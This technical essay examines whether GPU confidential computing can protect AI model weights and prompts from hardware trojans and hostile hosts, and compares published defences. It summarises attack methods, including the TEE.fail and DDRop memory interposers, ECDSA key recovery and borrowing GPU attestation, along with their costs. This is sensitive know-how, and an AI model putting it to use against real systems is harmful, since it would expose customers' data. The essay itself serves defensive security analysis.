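A valid signature doesn't always mean the company approved the code, because companies sometimes lose control of their signing credentials. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* describes a case at NVIDIA. That certificate was for Windows software, so it would not have let anyone sign GPU firmware.

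NVIDIA has not published enough detail for outsiders to tell whether malicious firmware alone could carry out the whole attack. Firmware manages the GPU and sets up the firewalls around protected memory, so it has extensive control. But if the copy engines' circuits encrypt everything that leaves protected memory, regardless of the firmware's instructions, malicious firmware would need another way to get plaintext to host memory.

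Malicious firmware would be much easier to investigate than a trojan. The firmware that the driver loads is a file in the CVM's disk image, so customers can keep a copy of each version. If researchers later found a leak, they could examine the file, and old attestation reports would show which GPUs had run it. With a trojan, they would have to image the silicon, which destroys the chip and may miss the change.

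It would also be easier to remove. NVIDIA could revoke the certificate for that version's list of hashes and release a replacement. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* says that a revoked status means the driver or VBIOS version is no longer usable and customers must switch to another. Switching would stop further leaks but would not recover stolen data.

### Open and reproducible firmware

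Customers can confirm that a GPU runs the firmware version NVIDIA approved, but because the firmware is closed-source, they can't easily find out what that version does. The user in the forum thread also asked whether anyone could reproduce the measurements without querying a GPU, but the reply did not offer a way.

Publishing the source code would let outsiders look for code that sends data to the wrong place. They would also need a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the source gets an identical file, so that customers could calculate the expected hash themselves instead of taking it from NVIDIA.

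This would make a deliberate leak in the firmware much harder to hide, though reviewers can miss a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake. It would also help outsiders understand the chip, including whether firmware can turn off the copy engines' encryption. NVIDIA may worry about helping competitors and attackers. But when it denied that its GPUs contain backdoors, it listed "independent validation" among the ways companies should secure their products, and outsiders can't fully validate firmware whose source they can't read.

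Open firmware would do little about a trojan in the circuits, but it would close off an easier route to the same result, so an attacker would have to alter the hardware.

### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a small company published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated GPU confidential computing without altering the GPU. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board that taps signals, between a memory module and its motherboard slot. The interposer recorded the encrypted data passing between the CPU and DDR5 memory, the type used in current servers.

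*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on the attack, puts the equipment cost at under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000 for this kind of setup. The team bought old logic analyzers secondhand and assembled the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) reports that one version fits in a briefcase. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which the official threat model already assumes the attacker has.

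The attack works because Intel and AMD encrypt memory deterministically. If the CPU writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext, so an attacker can recognize repeated values without knowing the encryption key.

Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a signing key from an Intel CPU. The CPU signs with ECDSA, a digital signature method that picks a new secret number k for each signature. To speed up the calculation, the software fills a table with precomputed values, then uses successive groups of bits from k to choose entries. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software wrote it. When the same ciphertext appeared again, they knew which entry the software had read, which revealed the bits of k used to choose it.

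Once an attacker knows k, ordinary algebra gives the private key d. An ECDSA signature contains two public numbers, r and s, which satisfy:

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Here z comes from the hash of the signed message, and n is a public constant. Rearranging gives:

d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

The researchers needed only one signature to steal Intel's Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign attestation reports. The machine was fully updated and Intel's service rated it trustworthy, so they could use the key to produce valid reports for software running with no protection.

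Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5 server processors, extracting signing keys from OpenSSL inside a CVM even though AMD's defense against earlier attacks of this type was enabled. That defense hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but not from someone tapping the memory wiring.

### Borrowing a GPU's attestation

The researchers took a genuine attestation report from a GPU in one computer and presented it as if the GPU were in another, without extracting a key from any GPU. This worked because the report did not identify the CVM that was using the GPU. A customer normally relies on the CPU's attestation to show that the software requesting the GPU's report is trustworthy, but the stolen Intel key let the researchers forge that attestation.

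They tested this on dstack, Phala Network's tool for running applications in CVMs. A program for hosting code notebooks and a chat interface for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running unprotected. Customers of such a service would have sent their prompts to an ordinary computer whose owner could read everything.

A nonce doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward it to the genuine GPU and return a fresh report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation requires trust in the vendor's keys and does not show where the machine is. Attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection, has a related weakness. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden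 tested seven ways of linking the two, and none stopped an attacker from redirecting the client's data to a compromised machine.

### How the vendors responded

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research did not change Intel's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. A spokesman told Goodin that stronger memory protection would involve significant cost trade-offs. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations, for the same reason.

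NVIDIA told Goodin that physical security, together with protections such as Intel's, reduces the risk to GPUs, and that it would provide more details later. This was a weak answer, since the attack had just defeated Intel's protections. It also fits poorly with NVIDIA's white paper, in which Nertney and Mandakolathur say that one goal of GPU confidential computing is to prevent interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data. NVIDIA depends on CPU makers to protect the DDR memory, and those companies don't promise to stop this attack.

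Intel has indicated that it can't fix the encryption in existing CPUs with a microcode update. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data center, or accepting only specific CPUs in known locations. Some services have begun to do this. These checks would stop someone from running a fake confidential server at home, but would not protect customers from a dishonest cloud provider. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail in a real attack.

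### What a trojan costs compared with other attacks

Attacks on deployed servers have become cheaper since TEE.fail. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) describes an interposer that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. It makes the memory module silently discard some writes, so the CPU later reads old data that still decrypts correctly. On Intel systems, this let a malicious CVM pass attestation as a trusted one. In Intel's default memory mode, an attacker could also turn on debugging for someone else's CVM and read its memory in plaintext without changing its attestation status.

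That second result matters for model weights because a thief who read the CVM's memory could take them before the driver encrypted them for the GPU. The demonstrations were on CPUs rather than a complete GPU service, but they suggest that a host operator wouldn't need a GPU trojan to steal the weights.

Some recent attacks need no special equipment. *Mior* (2026) redirects the AMD security processor's memory accesses to a device the attacker controls, which leaves some of the CPU's protections uninitialized. A hostile hypervisor can then read a CVM's memory or forge its attestation. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. *SKYFALL* recovers data from AMD's CVMs by exploiting how the CPU predicts where data is in its cache.

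| Attack | Access required | Equipment cost | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Forged Intel attestation, used with borrowed GPU reports |
| DDRop | One physical visit and control of the host's software | $159 in parts | Forged Intel attestation; a CVM's memory |
| *Mior* | Control of the hypervisor | No special equipment | Forged AMD attestation; a CVM's memory |
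| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | Software access to an EPYC Milan server | No special equipment | The root secret for its attestation keys |
| *SKYFALL* | Privileged software on an AMD server | No special equipment | Data from a CVM |
| GPU trojan | The chip's design or manufacture, and later the host | No published estimate | Plaintext from the GPU |

These prices exclude the researchers' time, and the $159 also leaves out assembly. But the DDRop designs are public, so the next attacker would not have to repeat most of the work. For a cloud operator that wants one customer's model, an attack on the CPU is almost certainly cheaper than getting a trojan into a GPU.

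A trojan becomes more attractive when the attacker wants access to many servers. Parts for 10,000 DDRop interposers would cost about $1.6 million at the published price, but someone would have to install each one without getting caught. A trojan in the manufacturing masks would reach every server that used the chip without anyone having to visit it. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that attackers could also plant interposers while equipment is in transit. This would avoid some visits and be much easier than changing a chip, but an inspector who opened the server could find the extra board.

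Software attacks may stop working when the vendor releases a patch, and future CPUs could use stronger memory encryption. A trojan in the GPU would still work after either change, so it could suit a government that wants access for years.

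## Detecting and blocking plaintext writes from outside the chip

A check for leaked plaintext has to run outside the GPU, because a trojan could falsify anything the GPU reports about itself. It also has to run outside the host's control, because the host may be collecting the data. The check could therefore run in the CVM, in the CPU hardware that protects it, or on separate devices on the GPU's links. Researchers have built guards for the PCIe link that slow AI models by only a few percent. However, they designed them to protect uncompromised GPUs from hostile hosts, and nobody has published a test against a GPU that leaks.

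### Why the GPU's own counters aren't enough

GPUs have performance counters that record events such as executed instructions and memory reads. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used these counters to check whether GPU programs were behaving normally. It recorded them during trusted runs, divided the recordings into short segments and compared later runs with those segments. On two NVIDIA cards, the method detected four kinds of attack, including buffer overflows and Rowhammer. At best, it caught every attack without a false alarm. A proposed hardware version would slow programs by 4.6% on average.

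Almusaddar and colleagues assume that nobody can tamper with the counters. This is reasonable if the attacker can only run programs on the GPU, but a trojan could change the readings or send data through circuits that no counter covers.

### Checking shared pages from inside the CVM

The CVM's software could search its own shared pages for plaintext, since weights look different from random ciphertext.

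Many models store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format in which 8 bits form an exponent that gives the number's rough size. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve around zero, about 95% of them use only 6 of the 256 possible exponents. In ciphertext all 256 are equally common, so those six appear only 2.3% of the time. A page of 4,096 bytes holds 2,048 BF16 numbers:

| Contents of the page | Numbers with one of the six exponents |
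|---|---|
| Plaintext weights | About 1,950 |
| Ciphertext | About 48 |

One page is therefore enough to tell them apart. The difference is smaller for weights in 8-bit or 4-bit formats because these have less room for a pattern. A larger sample would usually still reveal it. Prompts stored as token numbers also stand out, because most of their high-order bits are zero. A stolen encryption key would not stand out, because keys are random too.

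The test fails if the trojan encrypts its output with a key that the attacker's host software also has. The leaked data would then look as random as a legitimate transfer.

A better test would check for data where the CVM expected none. The CVM could fill its idle shared pages with known values and check later whether they had changed. This would work even if the trojan encrypted the data, but a hostile host can also write to shared pages, so it could copy the leaked data and restore the old values within microseconds. A CVM scanning 1 GB of shared memory at 10 GB per second would take a tenth of a second per pass, so it would probably miss the change. The check is more useful against an intruder who has access to an honest operator's server and doesn't know about the check.

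A changed page also wouldn't show who had changed it. Finding part of the model in the page would be much stronger evidence that the GPU had written to it, because the host should have no plaintext weights to put there. The CVM could search the page for matches with its own copy of the model, but this would again fail if the trojan encrypted the weights.

Fewer and smaller shared regions would be faster to scan and would leave a trojan fewer places to write. But the CVM still needs some shared regions for its bounce buffers, and scanning them won't reveal data that a hostile hypervisor lets the GPU write outside the CVM's memory.

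### Accounting for every outgoing byte

A monitor on the GPU's link could observe writes to any part of host memory. It would compare the data leaving the GPU with a list of the messages the CVM expected.

Suppose the CVM requests 50 results in one second. Each has 4,096 bytes of ciphertext, a 16-byte authentication tag and, for this example, 64 bytes of completion signals. The GPU should send:

50 × (4,096 + 16 + 64) = 208,800 bytes

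If the monitor counts 848,800 bytes in one second, 640,000 are unexplained. At that rate, a GPU could leak a 50 GB share of a model in about 22 hours.

The total has to match almost exactly. In an earlier example, eight GPUs each leaked 16 kilobytes per second, which would add nearly 8% to this traffic. But if the GPU were also moving 5 GB of KV cache in that second, a monitor that tolerated an error of one part in 100,000 would miss up to 50 kilobytes. It would be safer to check the address and length of every write against the list and block any that did not match.

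The CVM would still have to check the tags, since a trojan could send plaintext in place of an expected message. With both checks in place, a trojan couldn't hide extra data in the ciphertext or the tag, because AES-GCM produces only one valid pair for a given key, IV and plaintext. It could still leak data through the unencrypted headers and signals that Gu and colleagues found, or through the timing of its messages. These channels might carry a key, but sending a model through them would be very slow.

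The monitor and the CVM need an authenticated connection, or the host could add the trojan's writes to the list. The monitor must also be able to read the packets. With bounce buffers, the contents are encrypted but the addresses and lengths are not, so the monitor can check those without keys.

Link encryption makes plaintext writes harder to detect. With IDE, a monitor on the link could still count bytes, but it couldn't tell a leaked tensor from a legitimate message of the same size because both would be encrypted. With TDISP, legitimate transfers may also go straight to private memory without tags for the CVM to check.

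The monitor could become one end of the encrypted link, but then it would handle plaintext and the customer would have to trust it. Otherwise, the CPU would have to do the accounting, because it decrypts the packets. This would be sensible on AMD and Intel systems, since the customer already trusts the CPU. On Vera Rubin, NVIDIA also makes the CPU, so it would be checking its own GPU.

### HETEE, an early separate controller

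*Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2019) describes HETEE, a design that puts a small trusted computer between the host and the GPUs. This computer, called the security controller, has its own processor, memory and operating system, and it runs the GPU's driver and CUDA.

The controller manages PCIe switches that can connect each GPU either to the host or to the controller. For confidential work, it takes a GPU away from the host and resets it. The host then places encrypted programs and data in a task queue. The controller decrypts them, runs them on the GPU and returns encrypted results.

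The prototype used four NVIDIA Tesla M40 GPUs and image-recognition models. It reduced throughput by an average of 12.34% when running models and 9.87% when training them. Processing a single task took 121.4% longer. Part of this delay came from a shortcut in the prototype, which ran the GPU software on the host because no GPU driver was available for the controller's processor. The extra data trips this required took up 14.6% of the total time, so without them a task would still have taken almost twice as long as on an unprotected server.

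The extra hardware for eight GPUs would have cost $2,779, about 4% of the price of eight Tesla V100s at the time.

Zhu and colleagues describe the controller as the only unit the customer has to trust, but they also assume that a reset returns a GPU to a trustworthy state. A reset can remove malicious software and leftover data, but not a trojan's circuits.

HETEE's layout might still keep a trojan from leaking plaintext to the host, because the GPU has no direct connection to the host during confidential work and its plaintext would reach only the controller. The weak point is the task queue, which is in the controller's memory but can also be read by the host. If the GPU could write there, the trojan could use the queue like a shared page to pass plaintext to the host. The controller would need an IOMMU or similar hardware to keep the GPU out of the queue.

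### ccAI, a guard on the PCIe link

*ccAI* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer design that moves encryption out of the GPU and into a guard on its PCIe link. The design is for the many accelerators that have no confidential mode. Software in the CVM encrypts data and places it in a bounce buffer. The guard decrypts the data for the GPU and encrypts the GPU's plaintext results before they reach the server.

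The guard reads the header of every packet and looks up the sender, destination, type and address in a table of rules. It then takes one of four actions:

- It blocks the packet if no rule allows it.
- It encrypts or decrypts weights, prompts and results, and checks that nobody has altered them.
- It leaves less sensitive data, such as register settings, in plaintext but checks its integrity.
- It passes routine packets, such as interrupts, unchanged.

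The CVM sends the rules to the guard in encrypted form, so the host can't change them.

Most of the measured slowdowns were small:

| Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B on an A100, one question at a time | 0.05% to 0.7% |
| The same model, up to 96 questions at once | 0.5% to 5.7% |
| Delay before the model's first token | 0.6% to 6.1% |
| Nine language models, one question at a time | Up to 4.8% |
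| Five accelerators from three makers | Up to 2.4% |
| PCIe link at half speed | About 4.5%, compared with 0.7% at full speed |

Wang and colleagues give the range as 0.05% to 5.67%, but this omits one result of 6.13% for the delay before the first token. The low figures depend on sending instructions to the guard in batches. Without batching and their other optimizations, a response took about nine times as long.

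The ccAI paper compares its system favorably with the H100, citing studies that found the H100's confidential mode added more than 20% to response times. NVIDIA's tests on a B300 found that confidential mode reduced output by only 1.0% to 7.5%, so the comparison depends heavily on the chip and the workload.

The threat model "trusts the authenticity of the hardware vendor" and assumes that the accelerator's firmware contains no malicious code. But the guard could still stop many leaks from a trojan. It would encrypt data that the trojan wrote to addresses reserved for results and block writes to addresses that no rule covered. Plaintext would escape only in packets that the guard leaves unencrypted, so the customer would have to keep those few and small. Wang and colleagues' example rules cover requests from the CVM, but a customer worried about a trojan would need equally strict rules for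 requests from the GPU.

The guard also has to cover every route out. In an eight-GPU server, a trojan could send data over NVLink to an NVSwitch that has its own PCIe connection, so each NVSwitch would need a guard too. Vera Rubin's direct links between the CPU and GPU don't use PCIe, so this guard wouldn't work on them. Speed is another problem, since an H100's PCIe link is twice as fast as the one in the tests.

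Data travels between the GPU and the guard in plaintext, so someone with a probe could read it. ccAI therefore puts the GPU and the guard in a sealed case with pressure and temperature sensors, and the customer can check the sensors' status through attestation. The sealed case matters most if the cloud provider is the attacker, because the provider could otherwise bypass the guard.

### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

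Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) is a proposal for hardware that would let AI developers prove how they use their chips, for example to show that they comply with a treaty. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) also suggest using it to protect model weights. The main part is a guarantee processor, a small chip that monitors the accelerator and whose design is public. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both.

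In the strongest version, everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through an "interlock" that the guarantee processor controls. The interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box, so the customer doesn't have to trust the accelerator's internal circuits. This is close to what a defense against a GPU trojan requires.

Petrie and Aarne point out that an interlock on the accelerator's own die would be hard to remove. But the same foundry would then make both, and someone who altered the masks could change the interlock too. A separate chip on the link would be more independent, and so a better defense against a trojan.

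The network card has been proposed as the most promising part to replace, because it already handles traffic between servers and other companies can make it. A modified card could catch stolen data leaving the server, but it wouldn't prevent the GPU from writing plaintext to host memory, because those writes don't pass through the card. Servers may also have separate connections for the internet and for management, and each would need the same protection.

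A guarantee processor could instead plug into a spare PCIe slot and read the GPU's memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode currently blocks other devices from reading that memory. Reading it would also be a poor way to find a leak, because it would show what the GPU had stored but not what it had sent.

Petrie and Aarne estimate how much computing power encryption would need, as a share of an H100's. They assume 75 operations per byte and an H100 that performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second:

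share = bytes per second × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵)

| Data to encrypt | Speed | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe traffic | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink traffic | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| All traffic to and from HBM | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

The PCIe calculation lists the HBM speed by mistake, but its result is correct for 128 GB/s. These are rough estimates, not measurements, but they suggest that encrypting PCIe traffic outside the GPU is practical, which fits the results from ccAI.

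If checking every message costs too much, the guarantee processor could check a random sample. Suppose it checks a fraction q of the blocks leaving the GPU, and m of them contain leaked data. The chance of missing all m is:

(1 − q)ᵐ

A 400 GB model fills about 98 million blocks of 4,096 bytes. Checking one block in a million would inspect about 98 of them and almost certainly catch a theft of the whole model, but it would almost never catch the theft of an encryption key that fits in one block. The check must also be able to recognize a bad block, for example by its address.

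The guarantee processor could contain a trojan too. Petrie and Aarne suggest publishing its design and checking randomly sampled chips against it, which is easier for a small chip than for a GPU. Another option is to use an FPGA, a programmable chip whose owner decides after manufacture what each part does, so a trojan's designer couldn't know in advance where the important circuits would be. The prototypes of HETEE and ccAI both used FPGAs.

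They also suggest using three guarantee processors from different makers and following the majority. That would overrule one processor that made a wrong decision, but it wouldn't necessarily keep data secret, because if all three could read the plaintext, any one of them might leak it.

An existing FlexHEG prototype measures power use, which is far more limited than inspecting all of a GPU's traffic. Petrie and Aarne wanted a system that was ready by 2027. They estimated that if accelerator makers built the hardware into their products, replacing the older chips used for the most advanced AI would take 3.7 to 7.9 years, but a separate guard could arrive sooner.

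### Scrambling the model's layout

Other defenses are designed to make data less useful if it escapes. The CloakLM software scatters a model's weights around the GPU's memory by loading the layers in random order, then periodically changing which physical pages hold each tensor. It also fills idle PCIe capacity with meaningless traffic to slow down theft.

The software reduced the share of memory in which neighboring pages held neighboring parts of the model, from 91% to 2% for Llama 3.1 8B. Shuffling took 1.6 to 3 seconds, and *CloakLM* reports no measurable slowdown in normal use if the shuffling is done once every 1,000 steps.

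In the main test, the attacker had a copy of the GPU's memory and knew the model's architecture. Without CloakLM, it took about eight hours to reconstruct an 11 GB portion of a model. With CloakLM, even 64 MB was out of reach in the same time. At 2 MB per page, 64 MB fills 32 pages, which have this many possible orders:

32! ≈ 2.6 × 10³⁵

Nobody could try them all, but an attacker who found a way to recognize pages that belong together would have to try far fewer.

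CloakLM would do little against a GPU trojan. The GPU needs each page's location to run the model, and a trojan with access to those locations could read the tensors in their proper order. *CloakLM* acknowledges that its defense fails if an attacker can read the page mappings. It also assumes that the host can be trusted, along with the drivers and firmware of the GPUs that run the model.

The meaningless PCIe traffic could help a trojan by making unexplained writes harder to notice. A traffic monitor would need an exact list of that traffic.

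### Masking and splitting the data

Masking hides a user's data from the GPU while still using the GPU for most of the arithmetic. Suppose the GPU has to multiply an input X by a weight matrix W. The CVM adds a random mask R to the input and sends X + R. The GPU returns:

(X + R)W = XW + RW

The CVM subtracts RW to get the answer. For example, let the numbers wrap around at 16, as hours do at 12. If X = 5, W = 3 and R = 9, the GPU receives 5 + 9 = 14 and multiplies it by 3 to get 42, which wraps around to 10. The CVM subtracts 27 from 10 and gets −17, which wraps around to 15, the correct product of 5 and 3. If R is equally likely to be any of the 16 values, nobody can infer anything about X from the number 14.

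The CVM has to calculate RW itself, which takes as much work as the original multiplication. It can do this in advance, but it needs a new mask each time. The GPU still has W in plaintext, so masking the input protects users but not the model's owner.

Masking works only for linear steps, such as matrix multiplication. The CVM has to do the nonlinear steps, so data keeps crossing the PCIe link. Each layer of Llama 3 70B has four groups of matrix multiplications with nonlinear steps between them. With one copy in each direction for each group, the model's 80 layers need 640 copies per token. At the 330 microseconds per copy that Yin and Wang measured on a B300, the copies alone would take about 0.2 seconds per token, limiting a conversation to about five tokens per second.

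Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier system, Slalom, that divided the work this way between a protected CPU program and an untrusted GPU. They object that splitting a model reduces its accuracy.

To hide the weights as well, the customer could split them between GPUs from two makers. The CVM picks a random matrix W₁ and calculates W₂ = W − W₁. One GPU gets W₁ and the other gets W₂. Each multiplies its part by the input, and the CVM adds the results:

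XW₁ + XW₂ = XW

If the arithmetic is modular and W₁ is uniformly random, neither GPU's share alone reveals anything about the model. An attacker would need a trojan in both makers' chips and would have to collect the data from both. Ordinary tensor parallelism doesn't provide this protection, because each GPU holds real weights.

This at least doubles the number of multiplications and keeps the delays of masking. It also requires exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas AI chips get much of their speed from approximate low-precision numbers. It is probably too slow for a large commercial service but might suit a small model whose owner cares much more about secrecy than speed.

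### Calculating on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption would let the GPU work without receiving any plaintext. The textbook version of RSA, an older encryption method, shows how this works for multiplication. It encrypts a number by raising it to the power of 3 and taking the remainder after dividing by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. Multiplying the two ciphertexts gives 248, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner of the secret key decrypts 17 by raising it to the power of 7 and again taking the remainder, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

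This toy version is insecure and can only multiply. Fully homomorphic encryption can both add and multiply, which is enough to build or approximate the other steps in a model. If the customer encrypted both the weights and the prompts, a trojan could leak only ciphertext.

The obstacle is performance overhead. Wang and Oswald write that TEEs are faster and easier to deploy than cryptographic methods, but compare the two only in general terms. There seems to be no good published figure for the overhead on the largest current models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that the technique wasn't ready, but the field may have advanced since then.

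### Which designs allow for a dishonest accelerator

Most of these designs assume an honest accelerator, although some would limit a dishonest one anyway.

| Design | Does the threat model include a dishonest accelerator? | What a trojan could still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowScope | No, it trusts the counters | Everything | 4.6% slowdown for the hardware version |
| HETEE | No, it trusts the GPU after a reset | Anything the GPU can write to the task queue | 12.34% lower throughput when running models |
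| ccAI | No, it trusts the vendor and firmware | Data in packets the guard leaves unencrypted, or sent by another link | 0.05% to 6.1% slowdown |
| FlexHEG interlock | Yes | Small amounts through timing or permitted messages | No measurements |
| CloakLM | No, it trusts the GPU's firmware | Everything | No measurable slowdown |
| Masked inputs | Yes, for users' data | The weights | About 0.2 seconds per token for copying alone |
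| Weights split between two makers | Yes, unless both chips have trojans | The inputs, unless the CVM masks them too | At least twice the multiplications, plus copying |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Only ciphertext | Much slower, with no current figure |

A PCIe guard like ccAI's is the most practical of these for current servers because it doesn't require a new GPU and its measured overhead is low. Before relying on it, a customer would want it tested against an accelerator that sends plaintext to the wrong addresses. A programmable chip could send those writes, so the test wouldn't require a trojaned GPU.

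### What the SL5 standard asks of accelerators

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues gives the accelerator more responsibility, requiring it to protect the model even when an attacker controls the whole host. The accelerator has to control access to its own memory, keep its keys where the host can't reach them, and encrypt its links to other accelerators. It must block the host's access to its memory before decrypting data, and finish encrypting the results before restoring that access.

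The accelerator must also reject unsigned code, including the small programs that perform each step of a model's calculation. A hostile host could still run approved programs in a harmful order, such as one that copies weights into a buffer followed by one that exports the buffer. The draft suggests either making the firmware enforce an approved sequence or combining the steps into larger programs and checking those for leaks.

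According to Thiergart and colleagues, current chips fall short of these requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell relies on the CPU's TEE to isolate memory and verify code. Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, more promising. It removes the CPU from the TCB, lets the accelerator control its own memory and has the accelerator's firmware verify the order of tasks.

Removing the CPU from the TCB would help against attacks such as TEE.fail and DDRop, which exploit the CPU's memory protection. But Ascend-CC still requires trusting the accelerator, which holds the keys, handles the plaintext and enforces the rules. A trojan in the accelerator could leak the data just as it could on an NVIDIA GPU.

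The draft's other supply-chain measures are more general. It recommends that organizations use several suppliers where possible, and suggests custom development for critical components whose supply-chain risk is unacceptable. Few AI companies could afford custom development of a leading accelerator.

The draft has a stricter rule for network traffic between buildings, which must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw or backdoor in one doesn't expose the data. The draft doesn't apply this rule to accelerators, but a PCIe guard from a second maker would give similar protection. The GPU would encrypt its output, the guard would encrypt it again and block unexpected writes, and the CVM would remove both layers.
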